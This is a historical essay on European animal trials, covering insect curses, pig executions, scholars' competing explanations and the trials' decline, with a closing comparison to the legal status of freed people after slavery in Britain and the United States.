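On 22 May 1479 Berne authorized its chancellor, Thüring Fricker, to prosecute grubs, and the trial was over by 29 May. The grubs' defender, Jean Perrodet of Fribourg, was by all accounts a poor one. Bishop Benedict of Montferrand found against the grubs and cursed them "in the person of Jean Perrodet", meaning only that Perrodet represented them. The curse did not drive the grubs away, and the chronicler Schilling blamed its failure on "our sins".

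Dinzelbacher sees the Lausanne documents as proof that educated people expected insects to understand speech and even to reply, citing the bishop's claim to have heard the grubs' answer. But in the longer text that Evans translates, the grubs had replied through their procurator, so the bishop had been listening to Perrodet. Schmid's warning, which addressed the grubs directly, is better evidence for Dinzelbacher's view.

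### The arguments on both sides

The pests' claim to food was hard to deny. The villagers of Saint-Julien asked only that the weevils eat somewhere else, not that they starve. The court at Chiavenna recognized the caterpillars' right to live as long as this did not reduce the happiness of people, to whom the lower animals were subject. Human dominion therefore limited the animals' claim without cancelling it. In Brazil, around 1713, a lawyer defending termites against the Franciscan friars whose monastery they were eating also argued that the termites had been there first and worked harder than the friars.

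In Bailly's specimen speech, the advocate for the insects challenges the whole proceeding. Quoting Ulpian on animals from the *Digest*, he argues that only a creature with reason and will can do wrong, so the summons is void. He adds that insects cannot make contracts, commit delicts or appoint a lawyer. Because they cannot appoint a lawyer, he argues, the judge has no power to appoint one for them, which would invalidate his own appointment.

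The villagers' lawyer replies that the law may not punish an irrational creature for what it has done but may stop it from doing more harm, just as people restrain a madman. Chassenée had drawn the same distinction in 1531. On this view, the trial is meant to remove a danger rather than to punish, so the court does not have to decide guilt. The creature must still understand the court's order, however, because an order to leave within six days, unlike a locked door that holds a madman, works only on those who can understand it.

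The words of a curse might still have worked on insects that could not understand them, if the words had a power of their own. Dinzelbacher notes that priests routinely blessed salt, milk and cheese. The priests presumably did not think these foods understood the blessing, so they may have expected God to act on a curse against insects in much the same way.

The defence also argued that God had sent the pests to punish sinners, and that driving them away meant fighting God. Bailly's villagers answered that turning to the Church was itself submission to God's will. The official at Saint-Julien had taken the defence's argument seriously in 1546, when he prescribed repentance.

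The most serious objection came from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. In New Advent's translation, *Question 76. Cursing*, he holds that blessings and curses properly concern rational creatures, because only they can experience good and evil. A curse on anything else makes sense only through its connection with people, as when God cursed the ground to punish Adam with its barrenness. Aquinas concludes that cursing irrational creatures as God's creatures is blasphemy, and that cursing them for their own sake is "idle and vain" and therefore unlawful.

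Evans credits Aquinas with an exception for animals that serve Satan, but the passage on cursing contains none. Aquinas mentions the devil in a separate discussion of solemn commands, translated in CCEL's *Whether it is lawful to adjure an irrational creature*. There he compares an animal to an arrow, whose flight is really the archer's act. Commanding the animal itself is therefore pointless, but a Christian may appeal to God, who directs all creatures, or compel the devil, who sometimes uses them to do harm. This permits exorcising any demon that is driving the locusts, but not cursing the locusts themselves.

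Chassenée tried to fit the trials into this scheme by saying that the anathema was really aimed at the devil. Dinzelbacher shows that this fails because the courts directed their formulas at the animals themselves, and no Christian court would have given a demon a lawyer or reserved a field near the village for it. Aquinas's objection therefore applied to most of what the courts did.

### What the pests' lawyers achieved

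| Case | What the pests' side obtained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flies near Mainz, fourteenth century | Land to retire to after banishment | A treatise by the canon lawyer Felix Hemmerlein |
| Field mice at Stelvio, 1519–20 | Safe-conduct and extra time for the young and pregnant | Local documents |
| Weevils at Saint-Julien, 1587 | An offer of land and an expert inspection | Court record without its ending |
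| Caterpillars at Chiavenna, 1659 | A recognized right to live, and land to be chosen | Incomplete court record |
| Termites in Brazil, 1713 | Land that the friars had to provide | The friars' chronicle |

The evidence for the first and last cases is weak. In Hemmerlein's story, the judge excuses the flies because they are small and under age, and in the friars' chronicle, the termites march to their new home in columns.

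The weevils of Saint-Julien had considerable formal standing. They were parties to the case, their lawyers received copies of the other side's pleadings, and the official sent experts because Filliol refused the land. No surviving record shows a pig being treated this way. But the weevils themselves did nothing in the case. They could not know that it existed, tell Filliol what they wanted or obey the court if they lost.

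*Human Drama, Animal Trials* (Sykes, 2011) concludes that formal legal rights for animals can serve human purposes that have little to do with the animals' interests. The villagers' request for replacement lawyers supports this, since they probably would not have asked for opponents unless they needed them to obtain a valid curse. But Filliol's complaint on the weevils' behalf that the land had too little food did concern their needs.

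Saint-Julien paid costs and Berne sent its chancellor to prosecute, so the people who brought these cases wanted more than to show off their learning. But some of the pleading looks like a legal exercise. Chassenée's question about whether animals were clergy had no practical use, and Bailly's advocates quote Ovid at length.

Ritual better explains why courts appointed lawyers for insects. Evans argues that the trial prepared the way for the curse, and that people believed the curse would be ineffective if any formality was missing. A defence lawyer was one of these formalities, so a court could appoint one without supposing that the insects would benefit. The right to be heard depended on what the procedure required rather than on who could use it. Virginia, by contrast, denied enslaved people an appeal even though they could have used one.

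The offers of land are harder to explain as ritual, because a curse did not require a compromise. The villagers of Saint-Julien gave up the use of some land, at least on paper, and worded the grant to protect the weevils' pasture. They may have hoped to please God by treating his creatures fairly, or they may have wanted to stop paying lawyers.

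## Historians' explanations of the animal trials

In 1283 the jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir, who compiled the customs of the Beauvais region in northern France, gave one of the earliest explanations. He thought lords kept the trials going for their share of the penalties. He objected that punishing animals wasted justice, because an animal cannot tell good from evil and does not know why it is suffering. Dinzelbacher agrees that the income of lords and lawyers helped the trials survive but doubts that it started them, and Gins points out that prisons and hangmen were expensive. Beaumanoir's explanation works best for the oxen and horses that Burgundian lords confiscated and sold, because a lord who hanged a pig had to pay for the execution and had no animal to sell.

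### Superstition and revenge

Evans, whose 1906 book is still the main source in English, attributed the trials to an "extremely crude, obtuse, and barbaric sense of justice" (quoted in Sykes). He classed them with witch trials and pointed to other peoples, ancient and modern, who punished animals. In 1919 the anthropologist James Frazer described them as acts of "deliberate vengeance" from the infancy of the human race, when people could not yet tell an animal's impulses from a man's motives.

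The dates are evidence against both writers' view that the trials were a habit left over from a more primitive age. Such a habit should have been most common in the early Middle Ages, but written evidence of the trials begins in the thirteenth century, and the known cases peak between 1500 and 1700, when Europe had universities and professional judges. Evans noted that medieval courts kept records badly, so the later peak may only mean that more records survived. But gaps in the records cannot explain why trained lawyers took part.

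Revenge is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Gins finds no evidence that courts applied the biblical rule of "eye for eye" to animals, and thinks it implausible that senior judges spent so much time on petty retaliation. This rules out childish rage as a motive, but a court can also punish slowly and expensively because it thinks a wrong deserves it. Humphrey prints a 1494 judgment in which a judge near Clermont sentenced a pig for killing a baby, citing "detestation and horror" of the crime as well as the need to make an example.

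### One practice or two

In 1891 the German legal historian Karl von Amira divided the animal trials into two kinds. Lay courts imposed criminal penalties on domestic animals that had killed people, while church courts used exorcism and excommunication to drive out vermin. Evans adopted this division, and most later historians have kept it. If Amira was right, a single motive is unlikely to explain both kinds, because hanging a sow was a response to a past death, while cursing weevils was meant to save the next harvest.

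A few cases fit neither institution. In 1474 the authorities at Basel burned a rooster believed to have laid an egg, because they thought such an egg would hatch a basilisk, a deadly monster. The rooster had killed nobody and was not part of a swarm. Historians sometimes put such cases in a third group, supernatural offences tried by lay courts.

Amira also called the proceedings *Gespensterprozesse*, or "ghost trials", because he believed their real targets were spirits. Dinzelbacher finds no mention of ghosts or demons in the lay courts' records. He adds that officials who executed an animal publicly to warn others cannot have been targeting the devil, since nobody believed a hanging would frighten him. Amira's division remains sound without the ghost theory.

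### The order of creation

Finkelstein explained the European trials much as he had explained the stoning of the ox in Exodus, as a response to an attack on the God-given order. In his view, an animal that killed a person had crossed the boundary between humans and the creatures below them, and a public ritual restored it. Medieval Karl notes that Finkelstein saw the trials as distinctively Christian, not as a primitive survival.

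Finkelstein's explanation accounts for why courts killed animals whose owners had done nothing wrong, but not for why England, which shared the same Bible and view of creation, had no known animal trials before the eighteenth century. English law instead had the deodand, the forfeiture of an animal or object that had caused a death. Burgundian custom also fits the explanation poorly. On this view, an ox that killed a man upset the order of creation as much as a pig did, yet the lord was supposed to sell the ox. Gins adds that he knows of no medieval account that describes an execution as restoring a cosmic balance.

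The historian Esther Cohen objected to Finkelstein's claim that the trials were uniquely European. She argued that many societies without writing had also prosecuted animals, though less formally, because their judicial systems as a whole were different. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a trial.

### Village custom and trained judges

In *Law, Folklore and Animal Lore*, Cohen (1986) places the animal trials between popular and elite legal culture. Qualified magistrates passed the sentences in properly constituted courts, so the trials were not folklore. But learned opinion alone would not have sustained them, because theologians and jurists often objected. Cohen thinks the church trials lasted mainly because ordinary people wanted them and hired lawyers to press for them.

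The petitions from wine-growers and farmers support this. The evidence is weaker for pigs, because lords' officers could prosecute an animal without any complaint from the victim's family. Cohen's account doesn't explain why people wanted a trial, but it does help explain the regional differences, since judges who followed local custom would treat animals differently in Burgundy and Normandy.

### A show of order

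Dinzelbacher gives the authorities a larger role. He argues that economic decline from the late thirteenth century, followed by epidemics and social conflict, made people more willing to react harshly to any disturbance. Meanwhile, courts had adopted a procedure that let officials prosecute without a plaintiff, which they also used against people accused of witchcraft. Officials wanted dangerous animals executed in public, and an execution was lawful only after a trial, so they extended trials to animals by analogy. Hanging an animal showed that the authorities were in control, even if it prevented no further harm.

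Some officials claimed that executions would prevent further attacks. In 1595 a court in Leiden condemned a dog that had bitten a child, and recorded that its death should "deter all other dogs". Dinzelbacher questions whether many dogs could have seen the execution, since they were chained up at home. The case contradicts his statement that courts never tried dogs.

Dinzelbacher adds four other causes: the Church's claim to authority over all creatures, the comfort people took in legal ritual, the income of lords and lawyers, and a tendency to treat animals as persons in emergencies. With so many causes, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the explanation as a whole. The individual parts are easier to test. England's resistance to Roman legal procedure may explain why its lay courts tried no animals, but Dinzelbacher admits that it cannot explain the absence of church trials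 there. He also does not know why Italy and Spain have so few recorded cases, or whether historians have not looked for them.

### Making sense of a death

Humphrey, a psychologist, concludes that people feared they were living in a world without laws of any kind, and that courts relieved this fear by redefining senseless events as crimes. He argues that revenge cannot fully explain the trials because people also punished objects, such as a Russian bell sent to Siberia for ringing too cheerfully when a prince was assassinated. Public safety cannot fully explain them either, because people also tried the dead. Pope Stephen VI, who took office in 896, had the body of his predecessor Formosus dug up, dressed in papal robes and convicted. Paul Schiff Berman, a legal scholar, similarly argued in 1994 that a trial turned a random death into a story with a culprit and an ending.

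Gins objects that Humphrey's account assumes medieval people lived in constant terror. Gins adds that a courtroom was hardly comforting for an owner or parent who might be blamed. The account also fits most of the deaths poorly because they were not mysterious. Everyone knew that pigs roamed the streets and could kill a small child. It fits a sudden swarm of locusts better, though the villagers who went to court about locusts mainly wanted the insects to leave.

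The legal scholar Jen Girgen suggested in 2003 that the trials may have served several purposes. Some may have given people retribution, and some may have warned owners to watch their animals or even, in the minds of those involved, warned other animals. This range of purposes fits the varied treatment of people connected to the animal. Courts usually left owners unpunished, but they fined the parents at Chartres and sent the owners at Charonne on a pilgrimage. Girgen's claim that medieval people generally condemned killing an offending animal without due process goes too far, because hunters and officials hanged wolves in the open countryside, often without a trial.

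The weakness of a mixed explanation is that at least one of its listed purposes will suit almost any case. Gins still agrees that it is not worth looking for a single motive for all the trials, and compares the search to looking for a "general theory of holes" that covers both children's sandpits and tank traps.

### Leeson's tithe model

Leeson, an economist, discusses only vermin trials and explains them by the Church's need for money. Farmers owed the Church a tithe, typically about a tenth of their crops. They could reduce what they owed by hiding part of the harvest, planting crops with a lower tithe rate or enlarging their gardens, which were often exempt, and collectors could rarely prove it. The Church therefore relied on threats of sin, excommunication and anathema, which worked only on farmers who believed in them. If a court threatened beetles with the same sanctions and the beetles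 left, farmers had some reason to think the sanctions were real.

Farmers knew that beetles eventually leave or die whatever anyone does. They would have been impressed if the beetles vanished a day after the curse, but this was unlikely, and they would have learned nothing if the trial lasted until winter. Leeson assumes that the court chose the length of the trial with this in mind. He borrows the theory of Bayesian persuasion, developed by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, which shows that one person can influence another by choosing how revealing a public test will be, even if the other is rational and knows the motive.

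The model has four quantities:

- *m* is the probability the farmer gives to the sanctions being real.
- *t* is the tithe rate.
- *f* is the penalty he would expect from God, if the sanctions are real, for each unit of harvest he hides.
- *d* is the length of the trial, measured as the chance that the beetles will leave naturally before it ends.

Hiding one unit saves the farmer *t* and costs him *m* × *f* on average. He therefore declares his whole harvest if *m* is at least *t*/*f*, and otherwise declares as little as he can get away with. If his belief is already high enough, the court gains nothing from a trial. If it is too low, the court wants a trial just short enough that the beetles' departure would raise his belief to *t*/*f*. By Bayes' rule, the best length is

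*d* = *m*(*f* − *t*) / *t*(1 − *m*).

Suppose the tithe is 10 per cent and the expected penalty is 25 per cent of whatever the farmer hides. He will pay in full if he thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the sanctions are real, but he starts out thinking the chance is 20 per cent. The formula gives a trial long enough for the beetles to have a 37.5 per cent chance of leaving naturally. Overall, they leave half the time, and when they do, his belief rises to exactly 40 per cent. If his harvest is worth 100 florins and he can get away with declaring 60, he would pay 6 florins without a trial. With a trial, he pays 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8.

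Leeson uses the formula to predict that courts would draw out vermin trials instead of condemning the pests at once, and that trials would last longer where belief in the Church's powers was stronger, as long as it was still too weak to make people pay. He could not test the second prediction because too little is known about how belief varied. He also expects the trials to appear where and when heretics had weakened that belief.

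Leeson supports the first prediction with the repeated adjournments, especially the eight months at Saint-Julien. To test his prediction about place, he mapped 46 trials from Evans's list, dated between 1450 and 1700, and compared them with areas where the Waldensians were strong or where courts held at least a dozen witch trials. Some Waldensians denied that God had commanded tithes, and they rejected the clergy's power to excommunicate. Leeson uses witch trials as a rough sign of heresy because churchmen often equated Waldensians with witches. The vermin trials cluster in eastern France, northern Italy and western Switzerland, and each cluster overlaps with one of the Waldensian or witch-trial areas.

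He compared the timing of 62 vermin trials with that of 572 witch trials between 800 and 1800. Vermin trials rose about half a century after witch trials did, and both had become rare by the late seventeenth century. In 1690 the Duke of Savoy gave the Waldensians the right to practise their religion, and the vermin trials virtually ended soon afterwards.

Leeson also ran a regression on nine regions over ten centuries. Regions and centuries with more witch trials had more vermin trials, with a coefficient of 0.54, or 0.41 after he allowed for differences between regions and between centuries. The size of the effect is hard to interpret, and at least one figure is probably a misprint. If the variables are numbers of trials, as he states, 0.54 means about one extra vermin trial for every two extra witch trials, yet his data contain about nine witch trials for each vermin trial. The standard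 error printed for the 0.41 coefficient, 0.019, would also make it significant far beyond the 5 per cent level the table gives.

### Objections to the model

Leeson calls his evidence "far from definitive". His lists are incomplete and include some witch trials that Protestants held, and he accepts that other causes could produce the same pattern. One possible cause is the spread of courts and lawyers, which would have increased both kinds of trial without any plan to collect tithes. The geographic match is also imperfect, since Leeson counts Apulia and Calabria in southern Italy among the Waldensian areas, but none of his three clusters is there.

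The evidence on delay is weak because it includes no comparison between vermin trials and other church lawsuits, which may have been just as slow. At Saint-Julien, the harvest and passing troops caused part of the delay. Berne's 1479 prosecution of grubs ended about a week after the city authorized it.

A more serious problem is the model's assumption that the farmer will conclude the sanctions are worthless if the beetles stay after being cursed. People could blame their own sins instead, as the chronicler Schilling did at Berne. Dinzelbacher says the procedure usually failed, yet people went on asking for it. If failures did so little damage to belief in the sanctions, the court had much less reason to avoid a quick trial.

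Gins criticizes Leeson for treating common people as ignorant and easily manipulated. This is only partly fair, since the farmer in Leeson's model reasons correctly and knows what the court is doing. Dinzelbacher's point that villagers started these cases does not refute the model either, because the model also begins with the villagers' appeal, and the court chooses only the length of the trial.

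The best evidence for Leeson's explanation is that the courts mentioned tithes. In 1516, a court at Troyes told the people who had complained of insects to pay their tithes "without fraud". The clergy plainly saw pests as an occasion to ask for payment. But Leeson has no tithe receipts from before and after a trial, so he cannot show that any trial raised revenue.

### Closer to humans or further below them

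More recently, historians have disputed what the trials show about the status of animals. Dinzelbacher thinks the trials were part of a wider change in which the gap between humans and animals narrowed from the twelfth century on. He cites animal stories that mirrored human virtues and vices, and the half-human creatures in Gothic art. Legal History Miscellany (2018) also calls the line between humans and animals blurry, and describes an eleventh-century mosaic at Torcello, near Venice, in which resurrected animals vomit up the people they have eaten.

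Dinzelbacher infers from a rule about shipwrecks that the law could treat an animal as a person in special situations. Several codes from the thirteenth century onwards let a shipowner keep the goods on a stranded ship if one man or one animal, such as a dog or cat, had survived. This is weak evidence, because the rule protected the shipowner's goods and did nothing for the surviving animal.

Gins argues that the trials enforced human superiority. At Savigny the clerk named the judge, the witnesses, the hangman and the dead boy, but none of the pigs, and he described the sow as Bailly's property throughout. By following legal procedure carefully, the court presented human beings as the one species that makes laws and acts on reason, an idea Gins calls *Homo Legifer*, the lawmaking human. He also suggests that a modern assumption that only persons can be criminals has misled historians. In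 his view, a medieval court could declare an animal a criminal without thinking of it as a person.

This correction is important because it removes the main reason for thinking that a murder charge raised a pig's status. It also fits the fact that nobody inquired into what the pigs understood. But Gins builds his case mostly on one trial, and his own warning against general theories applies to it. He mentions one exception to the pigs' lack of names, a pig called Verray that the people of Saint-Prix hanged in 1444 for killing a girl. Another historian, Lesley MacGregor, sees the name as a sign of how close villagers were to their animals.

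Sykes takes a position between these two. She criticizes the American lawyer Steven Wise, who, like Finkelstein, sees the trials as a way to reinforce the boundary between humans and animals. She asks why, if that was all people wanted, they did not just kill the animal in public. The people of Ypres threw cats from a tower every year without trying them. She also cites a French court that condemned a man for having sex with a donkey but acquitted the donkey, after local people signed a certificate of its good character. The donkey's character would not have mattered if it had been a mere thing. Sykes concludes that the trials asserted human power over animals while putting animals, at least formally, in the position of people.

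Her lesson for people who want animals to have legal personhood today is that the label "person" or "property" matters less than whether a legal system tries to consider the animal's point of view. The lesson is persuasive, but some of her evidence is weak. She relies heavily on Evans, repeats his claims that courts tortured animals and dressed them in human clothes, and says it is less important to check exactly how many pigs were hanged. She cites the costume at Falaise, but the original receipt does not support it.

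Gins and Sykes disagree less than they seem to, because Gins writes about pigs and much of Sykes's evidence comes from church cases, in which the animals had lawyers.

Arseneault and Collard (2023), in *Crimes against Reproduction*, proposed a different link between the trials and human power, connecting the secular cases with the control of reproduction. Deckha (2025), in *Learning from the Animal Trials in the Anthropocene*, welcomes their idea of a "reproductive order" and shares their concern about the intensive breeding of animals for food. The idea suits cases in which livestock killed young children, but it is less clear how it applies to a horse that killed a grown man.

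### Testing the explanations

Few of these writers stated predictions, so most of the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments. Pig trials were concentrated in northern and eastern France, and vermin trials in eastern France, northern Italy and western Switzerland.

| Explanation | Place | Date | Species | Court | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superstition and revenge | Fails: expects the least learned regions | Fails: expects an early peak | Partly: expects any harmful animal, but wolves got no trial | Fails: expects no trained judges | No prediction |
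| Two institutions | Partly: expects two maps, but they overlap | Fits: church trials appear later | Fits: single livestock, groups of pests | Fits: lay and church courts | No prediction |
| Order of creation | Fails: expects England too | Partly: does not explain the late start | Partly: fits pigs, but Burgundy sold oxen and horses | No prediction | Fits: usually unpunished |
| Custom and learned law | Fits, but would fit almost any map | Fits: expects trials once lawyers were common | Fits: custom distinguished species | Fits: regular courts | Fits: treatment varied |
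| Order in a crisis | Partly: Italy and Spain unexplained | Partly: fits the start better than the peak | Partly: wolves also caused alarm | Partly: villagers, not officials, began church cases | Fits: executions warned them |
| Making sense of harm | Fails: expects trials everywhere | Partly: does not explain the late start | Partly: fits swarms better than pigs | No prediction | No prediction |
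| Mixed purposes | No prediction | No prediction | Fits: known dangers | No prediction | Fits: a few punished |
| Tithe payment | Fits roughly: areas of heresy | Fits roughly: periods of heresy | Fits: pests that leave unaided | Fits: church courts | Not applicable: pests had none |
| Human superiority | No prediction | No prediction | Fits: animals that killed people | Fits: courts that could impose death | Fits Savigny: owner unpunished |

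Amira's theory scores well partly because he built it from the difference in species and courts, so those two columns do not really test it. Leeson's theory scores well because he claims less than the others do. It covers only vermin, so the cases of pigs that killed children are not evidence for or against it.

Leeson explains curses on insects and Gins explains the hanging of pigs, so both can be right. Cohen and Dinzelbacher describe the courts and procedures that made trials possible, which is compatible with almost any motive for holding one. Two explanations can also be true of the same trial if the participants had different motives. For example, the wine-growers of Saint-Julien may have gone to court to save their vines, while the clergy may have used the case to collect tithes.

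Other explanations conflict. Finkelstein thought a pig that killed a child had upset the order of creation and that the pig's death restored it, whereas Gins thinks the court never accepted that a pig could upset that order. Dinzelbacher and Gins also disagree about whether a murder charge brought the Savigny sow closer to human status. The trial record favours Gins here, because the court asked the owner three times for a reason to spare the sow and never asked what the sow had understood.

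## How the two practices ended

Animal trials became rarer but have no date of abolition. Dinzelbacher found no code, town law or royal decree that allowed a court to summon an animal, so reformers had no statute to repeal. Slavery ended on dates fixed in law, such as 1 August 1834 in most British colonies and 6 December 1865 in the United States. Legislators then had to decide what legal status freed people would have.

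### The last animal trials

The fullest regional series of cases comes from Lorraine. Litzenburger found four there from the fourteenth century, five from the fifteenth, seventeen from the sixteenth, five from the seventeenth and three from the eighteenth. The last trial of a domestic animal there took place in 1662, and the three eighteenth-century cases were all against pests. In 1733 a court ordered the mice of Contrisson, which were eating the crops, to leave. The mice's procurator and a sergeant went to read them the sentence, and reported that the mice had withdrawn to the woods and were eating oak bark up to three feet from the ground.

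The numbers are small, and the Thirty Years' War may have distorted them, since it devastated Lorraine in the 1630s and ruined villages kept few accounts. The surviving pest cases may also make the practice look later than it was, because the medieval records of Lorraine's church courts are lost.

Phillips dates the end of animal trials in Europe to the close of the eighteenth century. This is about right for France, where the Parlement of Paris still gave judgment against an animal in 1726. Elsewhere, some cases came later. In 1806 a man in southern Denmark offered to rid his neighbours' houses of rats by taking the rats to court. A judge authorized the summons, and officers issued it in front of the infested houses, but the case ended when the authorities declared the man a fraud. Dinzelbacher finds traces of the custom in remote districts as late as the early twentieth century.

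Many of the seventeenth-century cases on older lists of animal trials involve mares, cows and donkeys that French courts ordered killed along with a man convicted of having sex with them. The man was the main defendant. These trials lost their legal basis in France in 1791, when the revolutionary penal code omitted bestiality.

### Critics from the beginning

Philippe de Beaumanoir attacked animal trials in 1283, less than twenty years after a pig was burned at Fontenay-aux-Roses in what many lists count as the first case. He argued that all crimes require intention, so an animal cannot commit one. He also objected that animals do not know why they are being punished. That objection would hold even if a sow could intend to kill.

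Pierre Ayrault, a criminal judge at Angers, published a short book in 1591 about trials of corpses, animals, objects and others who could not answer a charge. He argued that animals are not legal persons and that courts have no jurisdiction over them. Courts still hanged pigs for eating babies, and he explained these hangings as warnings to parents and nurses.

Other jurists defended the practice. Guy Pape, a fifteenth-century judge at Grenoble, concluded that a pig that ate a child should die. In the sixteenth century Jean Duret wanted such pigs hanged to wipe out the memory of the deed. The Flemish jurist Joost de Damhouder thought a court could punish an animal that had acted from its own natural malice, but not one that somebody had provoked. His distinction comes closest to an intent requirement for animals, although it resembles the Roman question of whether a horse had kicked because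 somebody hurt it. Litzenburger concludes that most learned writers opposed the trials throughout their history.

### Did the intent requirement end the trials?

According to a common story, animal trials ended when the law came to require a guilty mind. Nineteenth-century French jurists told an early version of this story. Kessler, in *French and American Histories of Animal Prosecutions*, quotes Jacques Berriat-Saint-Prix, who wrote in 1829 that "the progress of enlightenment" had banished a practice contrary to reason and humanity. Kessler traces this account to the German Historical School, whose followers described law as growing out of a nation's past and mostly improving. French lawyers described the history of punishment similarly, as a move from medieval cruelty to modern justice. They had a motive to see the end of pig trials as progress, but they could still have been right about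 why the trials ended.

The doctrine that guilt requires a guilty mind is older than the animal trials, which counts heavily against the view that it ended them. Roman jurists held that an animal could do no wrong because it lacked reason. Around 1140 Gratian, whose collection of church law became the standard textbook, copied Augustine's statement that an act is sinful only if it is voluntary. An English legal compilation of about 1118 borrowed another sentence of Augustine's, on perjury, which lawyers later turned into the maxim that an act does not make a person guilty unless the mind is guilty. The thirteenth-century English treatise *Bracton* states that there is no crime without the will to harm, and it excuses infants and the insane. Written evidence of animal trials begins only in the thirteenth century, and the known cases peak about 300 years later.

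French courts also applied the doctrine to people during the period when pigs were hanged. MacGregor (2019), in *Criminalising Animals in Medieval France*, notes that killers seeking a pardon often pleaded sudden anger, because the law treated homicide in hot blood as less serious than murder. Yet clerks usually used the word "murder" for killings by animals, even though nobody had examined the animals' intent.

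Some courts justified killing an animal on grounds other than its guilt. At Moyenmoutier in 1572, the judges sentenced a pig to hang so that parents would take better care of their children. At Arches-sur-Moselle in 1593, after a woman had killed her child and fed the body to her pigs, the authorities burned the pigs because the sight of them would remind people of the crime, not because they were her accomplices. Gratian had made much the same argument about memory four centuries earlier. Litzenburger doubts that this argument explains the trials in general, since courts that wanted people to forget would hardly have left carcasses on the gallows. But a judge who believed that pigs were incapable of guilt could still hang one for its effect on the people watching.

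The story is more plausible if it concerns how widely judges applied an old rule. In 1479 Berne sent its chancellor to prosecute grubs. In 1666 a member of the city's Protestant church council reasoned that an ox could not be punished, because it had received no law and so could not sin by breaking one. Berne had become Protestant by then, so the change may owe as much to religion as to criminal doctrine. Dinzelbacher says animal trials tended not to survive in Reformed countries, although the Dutch city of Leiden was Protestant when its court condemned a dog in 1595.

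Later English law gives another reason to doubt that the intent requirement was decisive. In 1846 a court upheld a penalty against a dealer who possessed adulterated tobacco without knowing that anyone had tampered with it. Over the following decades Parliament created many offences that required no guilty mind, especially concerning food, drink and factories. If intent had been the only obstacle to trying animals, these laws would have removed it, but nobody proposed using them to prosecute animals.

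### Owners, pig bans and church courts

Courts could make owners pay instead of hanging the animal long before the trials ended. In 1429, a court in Lorraine fined the villagers of Haumont and left their herd alone. This is Litzenburger's last example of judges there preferring a warning to an execution, and most of the region's trials came later. The French Civil Code of 1804 made owners responsible for damage done by their animals, even escaped ones, but the pig trials were over by then.

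The change is clearer in England, which had the deodand, the forfeiture of an animal or object that had caused a death, rather than animal trials. In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and, in the same session, allowed the families of people killed through someone's fault to sue for compensation. The reform concerned railway engines more than livestock, but it replaced this forfeiture with a claim against a person.

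Keeping pigs away from children would have removed the most common reason for a trial. In 1607 the duke of Lorraine banned the people of Nancy from raising pigs in the city. Litzenburger explains that the authorities mainly worried about polluted water, so any benefit to children was incidental. Officials could also deal with strays directly, and London's custom book of 1419 let anyone who found a pig in the street kill it and keep the carcass. This explanation fits the decline in trials in Lorraine after 1600, but villages kept pigs long after Nancy banned them, and no one has counted how many children the animals killed in each century.

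The weakening of church courts can explain only the end of the vermin trials. The Reformation removed these courts or reduced their powers in much of Europe, and France abolished its own in 1790. Even before that, villagers did not always need a lawsuit to act against pests. In 1719 the clergy and people around Nancy went in procession to a meadow at Tomblaine and excommunicated the grasshoppers that were spoiling the hay. In 1728 the priest of Eulmont asked his bishop for permission to repeat an exorcism of beetles in the vineyards. Litzenburger describes no lawyers in either case. People there kept cursing pests after they had stopped taking them to court, which makes it harder to accept Leeson's suggestion that the trials faded because the Church no longer had heretics to impress.

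Changing ideas about nature could explain why both kinds of trial ended. Descartes described animals as close to machines, and a machine cannot act from malice or follow a bishop's orders. Litzenburger thinks the trials gave way to Enlightenment thought in the eighteenth century. The timing fits, but direct evidence is scarce because courts seldom recorded why they declined to try an animal. The best-supported conclusion is only that officials found other ways of dealing with dangerous animals and pests, and that an argument Beaumanoir had made in 1283 then met less resistance.

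When criminal courts stopped trying animals such as pigs, the animals gained no protection, and people continued to kill them. Alexandre Sorel, a French judge whom Kessler quotes, observed in 1877 that his contemporaries dealt with dangerous animals "without any form of trial".

### British emancipation

Enslaved people had always been able to understand the law and answer for their acts, so ending slavery was no reason to exempt them from the law. They needed legal standing, which Britain gave them in stages, paying their owners first.

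The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 applied to about 800,000 enslaved people, most of them in the Caribbean. Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate their owners, roughly 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and gave the enslaved people nothing. Children under six became free on 1 August 1834. Everyone else became an "apprentice" who still had to work for the former owner without wages, for up to forty-five hours a week for field workers. Apprenticeship was to end in 1838 for domestic and other workers and in 1840 for field workers.

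Owners lost the power to punish apprentices themselves. Salaried magistrates, many of them sent from Britain, heard complaints from both sides. Apprentices could bring cases against their masters, as white servants could in Virginia in 1705, but magistrates could also have apprentices flogged or sent to the treadmill. After campaigners publicized these punishments, the colonial legislatures ended apprenticeship for everyone on 1 August 1838.

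### The Civil Rights Act of 1866

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in December 1865 but did not list the rights of the people it freed. Congress listed those rights in the Civil Rights Act, passed over President Andrew Johnson's veto on 9 April 1866. The Act declared nearly everyone born in the country a citizen, regardless of race or past enslavement. It gave citizens of every race the same right as white citizens to make contracts, sue, give evidence and own property, as well as equal protection for their persons. The same sentence made them subject to "like punishment, pains, and penalties, and to none other".

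The punishment clause of the Civil Rights Act of 1866 mattered as much as its clauses on rights. Virginia had made dozens of crimes capital only for slaves, and the Act made such separate penalties unlawful. Freed people were still liable for theft or murder, but a state could no longer hang them for a burglary that sent a white man to prison. An official who imposed a different punishment because of race faced a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

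Congress was responding to the Black Codes, which Southern legislatures began passing in 1865 to control newly freed people. Mississippi's codes were among the first.

| | Virginia under slavery | Mississippi, November 1865 | Civil Rights Act, April 1866 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suing | Only for one's own freedom | Allowed | Same right as white citizens |
| Testifying | Only against Black defendants, or in civil suits with a Black party | Only in cases with a Black party or victim | Same right as white citizens |
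| Land | No right to own any | No right to rent farmland outside towns | Same right as white citizens |
| Punishment | Separate crimes, courts and penalties | Old criminal laws for slaves re-enacted | The same as for white citizens |

Mississippi granted freed people some legal standing. A freedman there could sue a white man who robbed him and testify at the robber's trial, which James could not have done in Virginia in 1791. But the legislature also revived all its criminal laws for slaves and free Black people and applied them to the freed population, except where it had changed the form of trial or punishment.

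It also made leaving work an offence. A Black worker who left an employer without good cause before a contract ended forfeited the year's wages up to that point. Anyone could arrest the worker and collect five dollars, plus ten cents a mile, for bringing him back. Black adults without a job in January 1866 counted as vagrants and could be fined up to $50. If a freedman could not pay within five days, the sheriff hired him out to whoever would pay the fine in return for the shortest period of labour.

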